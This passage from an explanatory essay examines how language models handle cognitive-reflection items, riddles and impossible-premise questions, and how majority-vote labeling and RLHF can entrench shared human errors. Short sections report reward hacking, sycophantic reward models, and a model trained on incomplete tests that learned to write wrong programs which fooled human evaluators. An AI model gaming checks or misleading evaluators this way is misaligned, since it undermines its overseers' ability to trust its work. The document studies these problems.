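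One model, o4-mini, chose the lily pad problem after reasoning that it was a widely shared riddle and not part of the CRT. When told that the item had failed, it submitted the same problem again with the same justification. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the original CRT items when asked, so o4-mini probably had the information it needed to rule out its choice. Models built for long reasoning improved no more on their second attempts than the others.

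The standard was strict, because an item failed if any of three grading models rejected it. Human graders agreed only moderately with the models, so some rejected items may have been acceptable. The bat-and-ball tasks of Hagendorff and colleagues, which change only the objects and the prices, would probably have failed too.

This study shows how strongly a request for a CRT item leads models back to the published ones, as one would expect if those puzzles are prominent in their training text. It doesn't show whether models can solve such items. A model can have learned a puzzle this well and still be able to reason through it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the riddles.

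### A question that people find easy

In February 2026, models failed a question that was too new for them to have learned. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away. Should they walk or drive? The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post by a user named Kevin, who tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity. All four recommended walking. According to Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, a later test by Opper AI found that only 5 of 53 models answered correctly every time.

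The car-wash question meets the same three conditions as the bat-and-ball and Moses questions, but it tempts models much more than it tempts people.

To find out why, Li and colleagues measured how seven models with public weights divided their probability between "walk" and "drive" as the distance increased from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is close. The two curves had nearly the same shape. The need to bring the car pushed the models toward "drive" by a roughly constant amount, but at short distances this was too little to make it the more likely answer. Distance is irrelevant when the car has to be brought along, yet six of the seven models switched to "drive" only at some point between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

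The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered correctly at 100 meters because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 meters away. Its curve fell with distance like those of the other models. Anyone who asked only the 100-meter question would have wrongly concluded that it understood the problem.

A correct "drive" is therefore ambiguous. A model's answer may reflect the need to bring the car, or just a tendency to answer "drive." Li and colleagues separated these possibilities with pairs of questions. If the goal is to buy a gift card at the car wash, for example, the car isn't needed and walking makes sense. They wrote 100 such pairs about everyday choices, changing as little as one word (in one pair, "couch" became "lamp"). One version has an unstated obstacle that rules out the easy option, and the other does not. The score is how often a model chooses the more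 demanding option when the obstacle is present, minus how often it does so when the obstacle is absent. A model that chooses correctly every time gets the best score, and one that always answers "drive" scores zero.

Here are six of the ten models, with the human raters who checked the questions. The differences come from unrounded rates.

| Respondent | Demanding option, obstacle present | Demanding option, obstacle absent | Difference |
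|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 87.6 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 84.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 82.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 81.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61.0 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41.0 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 86.7 points |

All ten models answered as if there were an obstacle when there was none more often than they missed a real one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an obstacle, but it made the opposite error in 18 percent of its answers to questions without one. The models erred in the same direction on the altered riddles, where Claude Opus 4.6 also saw the most tricks. The problem is much milder here, since the strongest models came close to the human raters and one did slightly better. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which questions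 were clear enough to keep.

Models still make the original car-wash error, however. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on a separate set of questions and found that they did worst when an object had to be at the destination. They solved 61.5 percent of these questions on average, compared with between 82 and 93 percent for other kinds of obstacle. GPT-5.4 solved 60.6 percent, and DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before every answer, solved 57.8 percent.

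Changes to the prompt can produce or remove the error. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in 100 out of 100 trials when the prompt contained only a short reasoning framework called STAR. When the same framework was part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in products, the model got 0 or 6 out of 20 right, depending on the prompt. In the 6-out-of-20 case, seven answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of those seven recommended driving.

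A perfect score on one question can't show whether the framework improved the model's reasoning or just made it more inclined to say "drive". Li and colleagues found that one prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions with an obstacle but did not improve its score on the pairs. Only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model they had planned to test on the pairs improved the score. The car-wash question has also become famous, so a later model may answer it correctly from memory. The gift-card question now serves as an altered version of it.

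### Questions with an impossible premise

People overlook the false premise in the Moses question even though they know better. Newer models can make a similar mistake when the premise is physically impossible and the question contains numbers to calculate with. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 such questions. The impossible plans include carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 meters underwater and filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. A model passes only if it points out the problem and gives no plan or result that depends on ignoring it.

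Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models, passing 54.8 percent. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 percent, and eight models passed less than 30 percent. DeepSeek R1 was among these eight, with 23.8 percent, even though it reasons at length.

These figures overstate how often the models would make such mistakes in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues had a strong reasoning model attempt each draft question, kept the ones it failed, and rewrote the ones it solved to make the trap harder to see. They say they designed the set to expose weaknesses, not to estimate everyday error rates. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging a single model.

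How the models failed is more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 carried out the task without objection in 31 percent of cases, and in another 14 percent it recognized the problem but complied anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, recognized the problem but complied in 44 percent. Some of these models therefore behaved like a polite listener who hears "Moses", realizes that Noah was meant and answers the question anyway. Experiments found little sign that people do this.

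When Wu and colleagues asked again about the relevant facts without the surrounding task, the models could usually supply them, so in this respect the failures qualify as semantic illusions. It is less clear whether people would make the same errors. The errors have the same form as in the Moses question, but the questions were chosen because they fooled a model, and people might easily notice the problem with a slotted spoon full of water.

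### Where the human error remains

Models in 2025 still made some human errors. Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026), in *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, gave three questions to 169 people and, in August 2025, to the default free models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the questions is a CRT item, but each has a wrong answer that comes to mind easily.

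On a version of the Wason card task about checking passports, 19 percent of the English-speaking people were right, compared with at least 84 percent of each model's answers. But when the researchers asked whether "yes" or "no" is the more common English word, the models usually made the same mistake as people. GPT-4o gave the correct answer, "no", only 2 times out of 58. Claude Sonnet 4 gave it 19 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 34 percent, compared with 28 percent for people.

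The same models could do far better in another language. GPT-4o was right 84 percent of the time about the Hebrew words for "yes" and "no", and 92 percent about the Russian ones, where "yes" is the more common. On the passport task, however, it fell from 84 percent in English to 45 percent in Russian, slightly below the human score of 49 percent. The logic of the task is the same in both languages, so a model that had mastered it should not have done so much worse in Russian. The Wason task is also one of the most famous in psychology. Grander and colleagues had changed its content and told the models to ignore any puzzles they knew, but neither step guarantees that the models ignored them.

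### Which explanation fits which questions

For CRT tasks, the limited evidence favors better reasoning over memorization. ChatGPT-4's success in 2023 fits either explanation, because all of its tasks followed the published patterns. Jev's results on the versions without a trick are harder to attribute to memory. Models of this generation have presumably memorized the bat-and-ball problem, but the arithmetic is so easy for them that they may not need to rely on memory. A test in which several current models wrote out their own answers to altered CRT items would be much more convincing than one system's choices among four options.

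For riddles, the evidence clearly favors the view that models have learned the puzzles, at least when they answer quickly. Their scores fell on altered versions, most of their wrong answers were the kind that the original riddles call for, and they erred most on the riddles they had memorized best. The logic puzzles support the same conclusion for models from 2024 and early 2025, though badly worded variants may explain some of the errors. In both cases, the models' errors are the reverse of the human error. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an important exception because it shows that a model can memorize the riddles and still answer the altered versions correctly.

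Neither explanation works well for the car-wash question or for questions with impossible premises. When the car-wash question appeared, there was no published answer for models to repeat, and better reasoning should have made it trivial. A model seems to have the relevant fact but to give it too little weight compared with a short distance or a set of numbers that could be used in a calculation. The error resembles the Moses illusion, but it occurs on questions that most people would probably get right.

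Reasoning at length helps models with altered puzzles, but they still get many wrong. The three reasoning models in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' study beat their counterparts by 8 to 30 percentage points but still failed at least 40 percent of the variants. DeepSeek R1 did nearly as well as the human raters on paired everyday choices, but poorly on questions like the car wash and on impossible premises. Neither study of altered puzzles tested the same model with and without long reasoning, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may well do better.

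## What happens to a majority label when most labelers are wrong?

Developers collect several labels for each item so that one person's mistake does not end up in the training data. This works when most labelers get the item right. If most of them believe that the ball costs 10 cents, asking more of them makes it nearly certain that the developer will record 10 cents as the correct answer.

### Condorcet's theorem

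The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, his theorem is about a vote between two answers, one of them correct. It makes two assumptions about the voters:

1. They are independent, so learning that one voter is right does not change the chance that another is.
2. Each is right with the same probability p, and p is greater than one half.

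If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 1 as the number of voters grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties). The votes behave like tosses of a coin that favors the correct answer. With p = 0.6, about 60 percent of a very large number of votes are correct, which is a majority. With p = 0.4, only about 40 percent are correct, so the majority is almost certainly wrong.

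Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, applied this mathematics to training labels. If 2N + 1 labelers each get an item right with probability p, the majority label is right with probability

q = Σ (from i = 0 to N) C(2N + 1, i) · p^(2N + 1 − i) · (1 − p)^i

Here i is the number of wrong labels, and C(2N + 1, i) is the number of ways to choose which labelers give them. The sum stops at N because a correct majority can include at most N errors. For three labelers, the formula reduces to q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p). If each labeler is right 70 percent of the time, the majority label is right 78 percent of the time, but if each is right 40 percent of the time, it is right only 35 percent of the time. Sheng and colleagues call the case where p is below one half an "adversarial setting", although labelers who fall for a trick question are not giving wrong answers on purpose.

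### The vote on a trick question

Hagendorff and colleagues tested 455 people, who gave the correct answer to 38 percent of the CRT tasks and the intuitive answer to 55 percent. Without the atypical answers, which were neither correct nor intuitive, the chance that a labeler is right is p = 38/93, or about 0.41. With three labelers, the majority is right with probability 0.41³ + 3 × 0.41² × 0.59, or 36 percent if p is not rounded. The table extends the calculation to larger panels and to single questions, using the counts from the Waterloo students.

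| Question | p | 3 labelers | 5 labelers | 11 labelers | 101 labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRT tasks, pooled | 0.41 | 36% | 33% | 27% | 3% |
| Bat and ball, Waterloo | 0.32 | 24% | 19% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Machines, Waterloo | 0.34 | 27% | 22% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| Lily pads, Waterloo | 0.51 | 52% | 53% | 54% | 61% |
| Semantic illusions, pooled | 0.29 | 20% | 15% | 7% | under 0.1% |

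*Chance that the majority label is correct*

The pooled rows describe an average item, but individual items vary. On the lily pad question, p is just above one half, so extra labelers improve the majority label, but slowly. On the ball question, they quickly make it worse. The illusion row also includes some people who did not know the underlying fact.

Leaving out the atypical answers makes little difference. If they are included, a majority of three labelers chooses the correct answer 32 percent of the time, and the labelers give three different answers 9 percent of the time. A version of the theorem for more than two answers, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to List and Goodin, requires only that voters choose the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. In a large panel, a correct share of 38 percent could be enough for the correct answer to win if the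 wrong answers were scattered, but on a trick question most wrong answers are the same.

### A few such items in a large dataset

Across a whole dataset, labelers are right far more than half the time on average, so Condorcet's second assumption holds. But his first assumption, independence, fails because labelers who have never met still read the same wording, which leads them to the same mistake. The encyclopedia calls such an influence a common cause and notes that secret voting doesn't remove it. Within a single item the wording is fixed, so the labelers' errors may be independent, but on a trick item p is below one half and the second assumption fails.

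Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items with two possible answers each. Each labeler is right 90 percent of the time on the 980 ordinary items and 41 percent of the time on the 20 trick items, or about 89 percent of the time overall.

| Labelers per item | Wrong labels, ordinary items | Wrong labels, trick items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 12 | 110 |
| 3 | 27 | 13 | 40 |
| 11 | fewer than 1 | 15 | 15 |
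| 101 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

Using 11 labelers instead of one removes most of the errors, so developers are right to ask several people. But it removes only errors on ordinary items. With 11 labelers, almost all the remaining wrong labels are on trick items, and going from 11 to 101 increases the total of wrong labels.

Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for misleading questions. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions that favor the truth plus half the share that favor neither answer. In the invented dataset that limit is 98 percent. Eleven labelers do slightly better, at 98.5 percent, and accuracy falls toward the limit as the developer adds more. Dietrich and Spiekermann also proved that larger groups do better, provided that individual accuracy exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount.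 That result does not apply here, because individual accuracy falls 9 points short of one half on 20 items and exceeds it by exactly 9 points on none.

Sheng and colleagues explicitly assume that a labeler's accuracy does not depend on the item. This is a sensible simplification for a study of random noise, but it excludes questions that most labelers get wrong, so their advice about when to buy another label does not cover such questions.

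### Agreement looks like quality

Developers can't observe p directly, so they look at how much the labelers agree, and they commonly take strong agreement as a sign that the label is correct. This works very well on the ordinary items of the invented dataset, where all three labelers agree on the right answer 73 percent of the time and on the wrong one 0.1 percent of the time.

On trick items, three labelers who agree are usually wrong. If each has a 41 percent chance of answering correctly, all three give the wrong answer 21 percent of the time and the right one 7 percent of the time, so their unanimous answers are wrong in three cases out of four. With the Waterloo figures for the bat-and-ball problem, they are wrong in nine out of ten. A developer who keeps only unanimous items would discard many of the trick items, but most of those that remained would have the wrong label.

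Buying more labels for doubtful items doesn't help either. Sheng and colleagues found that choosing which items to label again is generally worthwhile, and they reason that an item with a dozen identical labels needs another one less than an item with two conflicting labels. A developer who follows this approach buys no more labels for a trick item if its labelers all agree, and if they disagree, the extra labels come from the same population and most of them will be wrong.

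Sheng and colleagues also describe a way to keep every distinct label an item received, each with a weight, instead of only the majority label. This keeps the correct answer, "5 cents", in the training data, but if the weights reflect the vote counts, the wrong answer, "10 cents", still counts for more.

The same reasoning now appears in work that uses language models as labelers. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) has eleven models vote on each text's category and takes the majority label as an approximation of the truth. It treats labels with many votes as more reliable and records how consistent the votes were. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors can share a cause. The first four chatbots asked the car-wash question all wrongly recommended walking, and a procedure of this kind would have recorded perfect agreement.

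### Weighting labelers by reliability

A simple majority gives every labeler one vote. If a developer knew who was careful, their votes could count for more. Dawid and Skene published the best-known method for this in 1979, and it needs no answer key. McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan (2021), in *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers*, describe the steps:

1. Guess the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
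2. For each labeler, use these guesses to estimate how often he or she gives each label when a particular label is the true one.
3. Use the estimated error rates to work out how probable each label is for each item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Judging labelers by how often they agree with each other can work very well when errors are independent, because careless labelers then disagree with the others more often than careful ones do. On a trick item, most labelers make the same mistake, so the people who answer correctly are the ones who disagree with the others.

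Suppose that four careful labelers and six hasty ones label a set of yes-or-no items. On ordinary items, the careful labelers are right 95 percent of the time and the hasty ones 90 percent. On trick items, the careful labelers are always right and the hasty ones always wrong, so the vote goes 6 to 4 for the wrong answer. If trick items make up a share t of the dataset, the two groups agree with the majority label at these rates (ignoring the rare ordinary item that the majority gets wrong):

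- careful labelers: 0.95(1 − t)
- hasty labelers: 0.90(1 − t) + t

The rates are equal when t, the share of trick items, is about 0.048, or one item in 21. Above that share, the method's first estimate ranks the careful labelers below the hasty ones.

When trick items are rarer, careful labelers still rank above hasty ones, but the trick items can still get the wrong label. If the two answers are equally common and labelers err equally in both directions, the third step is a weighted vote in which a labeler with estimated accuracy a gets the weight ln(a / (1 − a)). If 1 percent of the items are tricks, each careful labeler gets a weight of 2.76 and each hasty one a weight of 2.21. The four careful votes add up to 11.0 and the six hasty ones to 13.2, so the wrong answer wins.

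A larger difference in skill can reverse this. If the careful labelers were right on 99 percent of ordinary items, their votes would add up to 15.6, and the method would correct the trick items. But if 5 percent of the items were tricks, even these labelers would be outvoted, 13.5 to 11.0, because the wrong majority labels would have lowered their estimated accuracy. So the method can correct trick items when they are rare and the people who solve them are clearly more accurate on the other items. The second condition is plausible, since people who do well on the CRT also tend to do better on general ability tests.

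In the extreme case, every item is a trick. The first estimate then gives the hasty labelers an accuracy of 100 percent and the careful ones 0 percent, so the method treats a careful labeler's "yes" as evidence for "no". The votes can't correct this, because swapping all the inferred labels, along with the estimates of the labelers, would fit the votes equally well. The initial majority vote determines which of the two versions the method produces.

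Other methods also rely on agreement among labelers. CrowdTruth, an open-source tool that McCluskey and colleagues tested, scores labelers partly by how well they agree with one another. In their example, 19 of 20 labelers choose one answer, and the tool heavily penalizes the one who chose another. The tutorial *Estimate Consensus and Annotator Quality for Data Labeled by Multiple Annotators*, for the labeling tool Cleanlab, starts with a majority vote, trains a classifier on the result, and uses the classifier's predictions to help improve the labels. This can correct an isolated error if similar items have correct labels, but if the majority made the same mistake on all of them, the classifier will have learned that mistake.

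There is a good case for counting all votes equally, but it also depends on an assumption about labelers' error rates. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) worked out when a simple majority does as well as the best possible method, which uses the labelers' true error rates. In the simplest case, all labelers have the same error rate, below one half, and a simple majority does as well if the share of "yes" items lies between that rate and 1 minus that rate. With an error rate of 20 percent, for instance, between 20 and 80 percent of the items must be "yes" items. They also provide a way to check the condition from estimated error rates.

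The error rate in this result depends on an item's true label but not on the item itself. The invented dataset with 20 trick items has an average error rate of 11 percent, so it could easily pass the check even if most of its trick items had the wrong label. The result would still be correct, because it compares methods that use no information about individual items. Purificato and colleagues say that majority voting fails once wrong labels begin to dominate.

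### Models of difficult items

Since the trouble comes from particular items, one might expect a method that also estimates how hard each item is to find them. Whitehill and colleagues proposed such a method in 2009, called GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties). In GLAD, the probability that a labeler gets an item right is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the labeler's ability and β describes the item. β is always positive and is smaller for harder items. For a labeler with an ability of 2, the probability is 88 percent when β is 1 and 55 percent when β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, it falls toward 50 percent but never below.

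The hardest item that GLAD can describe is therefore one on which everybody guesses. Labelers with a negative α do worse than chance, but no item can make good labelers do so. If 59 of 100 capable labelers say that the ball costs 10 cents, GLAD can't represent the fact that most of them made the same mistake. Under the model, the votes can only mean that the item is fairly hard and that 10 cents is the correct answer.

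Majority labels are much more likely to be wrong when labelers share an error than when they guess. Suppose 41 of 100 labelers know the answer to a two-option question. If the other 59 guess, about half of them will be right by luck, and the correct answer will get around 70 votes. If they all make the same mistake, it will get 41 and lose. Guesses add noise to a vote, and enough of them can outweigh a few experts, but they don't favor any particular wrong answer.

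### Answer keys made by vote

Companies that buy labels often mix in test items with known answers and drop labelers who miss too many. This avoids relying on agreement among labelers if the known answers don't come from a vote. If the company takes them from an earlier round of majority labels, the majority's errors carry over into the test.

Suppose a test for labelers has 20 items and a pass mark of 90 percent, and its answer key wrongly gives the intuitive answer to two trick items. A labeler who answers all 20 correctly matches the key on only 18, the minimum needed to pass, so one mistake on an ordinary item would fail her. A labeler who gives the intuitive answer to both trick items can make two mistakes on ordinary items and still pass.

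The test also changes who labels the next batch. If it removed half of the people who would solve a CRT task and none of those who would give the intuitive answer, the share of correct labelers would fall from 41 to 26 percent. The chance that a majority of 11 labelers is right would drop from 27 to 4 percent.

Test sets for language models can have the same fault. If the answer key says 10 cents, a model that answers 5 cents loses a point, and a developer who compares models by their scores will prefer one that makes the same mistake as most people. A low score on such an item gives nobody a reason to doubt the key, because it looks like a weakness of the model.

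### From votes to preference data

A reward model can learn from every comparison, so preference data don't need to be reduced to a majority vote. This keeps the minority's choices in the data, but training can still turn a modest majority into a strong tendency.

Suppose that many labelers compare two answers to a CRT task, one correct and one intuitive, and that each prefers the answer he or she would have given. Using the figures from Hagendorff and colleagues again, 55/93 or 59 percent prefer the intuitive answer. Reward models usually follow what statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference d between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one answer to the other. To fit the data, the reward model has to give the intuitive answer a higher score by

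d = ln(0.59 / 0.41) ≈ 0.37

This gap is small, which correctly reflects a divided set of labelers. Developers train the language model on these scores minus a penalty for moving away from its starting behavior. The penalty is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, multiplied by a number β (unrelated to the β in GLAD).

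With only two possible answers, it is easy to find where training ends up. Let x₀ be the starting probability of the intuitive answer and x the probability after training. Training tries to maximize the average score minus the penalty:

x · d − β · [x · ln(x / x₀) + (1 − x) · ln((1 − x) / (1 − x₀))]

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

ln(x / (1 − x)) = ln(x₀ / (1 − x₀)) + d / β

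Training multiplies the odds of the intuitive answer by e^(d/β). With β at 0.1, the factor is e^3.7, or about 40. A model that begins with 95 percent correct answers and 5 percent intuitive ones has odds of 1 to 19 for the intuitive answer. Multiplying by 40 raises them to about 2.1 to 1, so the trained model gives the wrong answer 68 percent of the time. To stay correct more often than not, it would have to begin with more than 97.6 percent correct answers.

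The result depends heavily on β:

| Penalty β | Odds of the intuitive answer multiplied by | Intuitive answers after training (5% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 68% |
| 0.05 | about 1,600 | 99% |

Taking a majority vote first makes the problem worse, because it discards the disagreement that had kept the score gap small. If the developer gave each comparison to five labelers and kept only the majority's choice, the intuitive answer would win 67 percent of the comparisons instead of 59 percent. The score gap would rise from 0.37 to 0.70, and with β at 0.1 the factor would be about 1,070 instead of 40.

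This calculation assumes that there are only two answers, that the reward model fits the votes exactly, that training continues until it reaches the optimum, and that labelers prefer whatever they would have answered themselves. The last assumption is doubtful, because someone who sees both prices can check them, and 77 percent of the people in Meyer and Frederick's experiment wrote 5 when the question included the answer.

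The most important assumption is that the reward model learns this item separately from all others. A real reward model uses the same parameters to score answers to many kinds of questions. If labelers mostly prefer correct sums elsewhere, the reward model may learn to give correct sums a high score, and a few comparisons about a bat and a ball will not outweigh that. But if labelers make the same kind of mistake on many items, the reward model can learn that mistake, and the calculation becomes more realistic. ChatGPT-4 gave no intuitive answers to the CRT tasks, so at least one of the calculation's assumptions must have been false for that model.

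### Wrong majorities on record

Trick questions are the clearest measured cases of a wrong majority label. A majority vote among the Lancaster and Derby students would have set the price of the ball at 10 cents. Speckmann and Unkelbach's multiple-choice version of the semantic illusions is even closer to ordinary labeling. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many developers also buy labels, chose the intuitive option 53 percent of the time, even though the correct one was in front of them.

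But researchers wrote these questions to mislead people, so the questions don't show how often wrong majorities arise by accident. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (Kawase, Kuroki and Miyauchi, 2019) reports results on six sets of specialist questions that Li, Baba and Kashima collected on Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. Every worker answered every question in a set, choosing from four to six options. The numbers of wrong labels below are calculated from the published accuracy rates.

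| Subject | Questions | Workers | Wrong by majority vote | Wrong by GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 24 | 50 | 9 | 11 |
| English | 30 | 63 | 16 | 13 |
| IT | 25 | 36 | 6 | 7 |
| Medicine | 36 | 45 | 12 | 11 |
| Pokémon | 20 | 55 | 7 | 3 |
| Science | 20 | 111 | 9 | 9 |
| All | 155 | | 59 | 54 |

The majority was wrong on 38 percent of the questions, and in every set the best single worker did better than the vote. GLAD made the labels much more accurate in the Pokémon set but less accurate in two of the others. Kawase and colleagues note that most methods of combining answers implicitly strengthen the majority, and so fail when the majority is wrong. They instead look for a small group of workers who agree with one another unusually often.

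It is less certain that a shared misconception caused these errors. Kawase and colleagues model workers who lack expertise as guessing at random, but acknowledge that real workers may not. If 20 of the 111 workers had known the answer to a science question and the rest had guessed at random among five options, the correct answer would have received about 38 votes and each wrong one about 18. So on the nine science questions that the majority missed, either hardly anyone knew the answer or many of the wrong votes went to the same option. Accuracy rates don't show which happened, because they don't record which wrong answers people gave.

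These sets are also poor evidence of how common wrong majorities are elsewhere, because Kawase and colleagues chose them for their hard questions. They describe the datasets researchers usually use to test voting methods as relatively easy. Those include labels for pictures of birds and dogs, and judgments of whether a web page fits a search or whether one sentence follows from another. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* cites studies in which a simple majority did better than Dawid and Skene's method and GLAD when there were 10 to 20 fairly good labelers. Both observations suggest that trick items are rare in ordinary datasets, although neither is a count of them.

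Wrong majority labels are harder to count than ordinary labeling errors. Ordinary errors show up as disagreement among labelers, but labelers can agree on a trick item as much as on an easy one, so somebody has to check a sample of the labels against a source other than the vote. The sample has to be large, because if 1 percent of the items in a dataset had a wrong majority label, a check of 500 items would find only about five. The checker also has to avoid making the same mistake as the labelers.

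## Why did models trained on human judgments not keep the human error?

OpenAI used human judgments to train both davinci-003, which gave the intuitive answer to most CRT tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5, a further-trained version of davinci-003 that did so much less often. According to Hagendorff and colleagues, OpenAI had used human feedback since davinci-002. A model trained on human judgments could therefore still make the human error, then mostly stop making it after training on more human judgments.

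The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives people several chances to pass on an error. Trainers first write example answers for the model to imitate, then rank the model's own answers to train a reward model. For ChatGPT, OpenAI also had trainers write both the user's and the assistant's side of conversations. OpenAI has published little about this training, so any explanation of the drop in errors is partly guesswork.

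### The answers were already in print

About 60% of people who answer the bat-and-ball question say 10 cents, but most people who write about the puzzle probably do so to explain why that answer is wrong. Models learn from this writing, so they see the correct answer more often than they would in a survey of responses.

Davinci-003 had presumably learned from those explanations too, yet it gave the intuitive answer to all 50 bat-and-ball tasks. Published solutions alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two models, but they may explain why further training worked. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that when a model has already picked up a skill from text, training only has to bring it out. On many of the seven language tasks they examined, their largest models did about as well with five solved examples in the prompt as after training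 on the task. Davinci-003's rapid improvement on the machines type after two solved examples looks like the same effect.

This explanation is less convincing for semantic illusions, as Hagendorff and colleagues point out, because each depends on a different fact. But the trainers may not have needed to cover each fact. A warning in the prompt had already helped davinci-003 catch many more false details. Trainers who corrected the user's mistakes when writing the assistant's side of a conversation could have taught ChatGPT to catch false details without a warning.

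### Judging a solution is easier than finding one

The people who train a commercial model are not a random sample of the public, and a modest difference in skill can reverse a majority vote. MIT students answered Frederick's three items correctly 73 percent of the time, and Toledo students 19 percent. If the items were equally hard and all wrong answers to an item were the same, a majority vote of three students would be right 82 percent of the time at MIT and 9 percent at Toledo. A developer who hired only people with high CRT scores would get good labels on such questions. It is unclear how well OpenAI's trainers would have done.

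The trainers also had an easier job than the people who take the test. A trainer who ranks two answers sees both prices and, if the answers include explanations, the reasoning behind each. Most people in Meyer and Frederick's experiment wrote the correct answer when the question supplied it, even without an argument for it. The share might be higher with an argument, unless the wrong answer came with one too.

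*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence on what an explanation adds to a correction. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of reply: a persuasive one that agreed with the user, a short correction, and a correction that explained the mistake. Anthropic had trained the reward model behind Claude 2 partly on human choices. This model scored the persuasive false reply above the short correction 95 percent of the time, but it usually scored the correction with an explanation above the false reply.

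Part of that difference may reflect a preference for longer answers. The persuasive replies were also unusually strong, since Sharma and colleagues picked each from 4,096 attempts. Still, the result suggests that a labeler is much more likely to accept a worked solution than a bare "5 cents". ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning in almost all its answers to the CRT tasks. If OpenAI's trainers ranked answers like these, they saw the reasoning as well as the result.

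### Answers that a program can check

For some questions, developers no longer need people to judge a model's answers. The 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares the model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer, and it runs the model's code on a set of tests. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model at this stage because a language model can find ways to raise its score from such a model without giving better answers.

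A small invented example shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose a model answers the bat-and-ball question ten times and writes "5 cents" twice and "10 cents" eight times. The program gives each correct answer 1 point and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4. DeepSeek's method subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

- each correct answer gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2
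- each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5

Training then makes the two correct answers more likely and the eight wrong ones less likely, whereas a vote among the same ten answers would have chosen 10 cents. The model must sometimes find the right answer, because if all ten attempts are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The known answer must also come from somewhere other than a vote.

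Training of this kind probably became important too late to explain ChatGPT's scores in 2023, but it is a good explanation of why later reasoning models do well at arithmetic. However, it corrects only the errors that the check catches. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small programming model with a deliberately incomplete check. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, but the model only had to pass the two simplest to earn its reward. The researchers chose this rule because it resembled what people do. In a pilot study, their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

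Training barely improved the programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They accepted 29.6 percent of the wrong programs written before the training and 47.9 percent of those written after it. The new programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test a student thought of. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being fully correct, the models got better at their tasks, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. A program can fully check an answer to the bat-and-ball problem by comparing it with the correct number.

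### Averaging many teachers

A model can sometimes do better than all the people whose examples it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Transcendence* by training small language models on games from the chess website Lichess, using only players below a certain rating. The models learned to predict the next move and never saw the rules or the players' ratings. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached ratings of about 1,500.

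The improvement depended on the temperature setting. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned its data perfectly chooses each move as often as the players did, and Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't beat the best of those players. At a temperature near 0, it nearly always plays the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote. When weak players make different blunders, the vote removes them. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the average chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points per position, but in some positions by more than 5.

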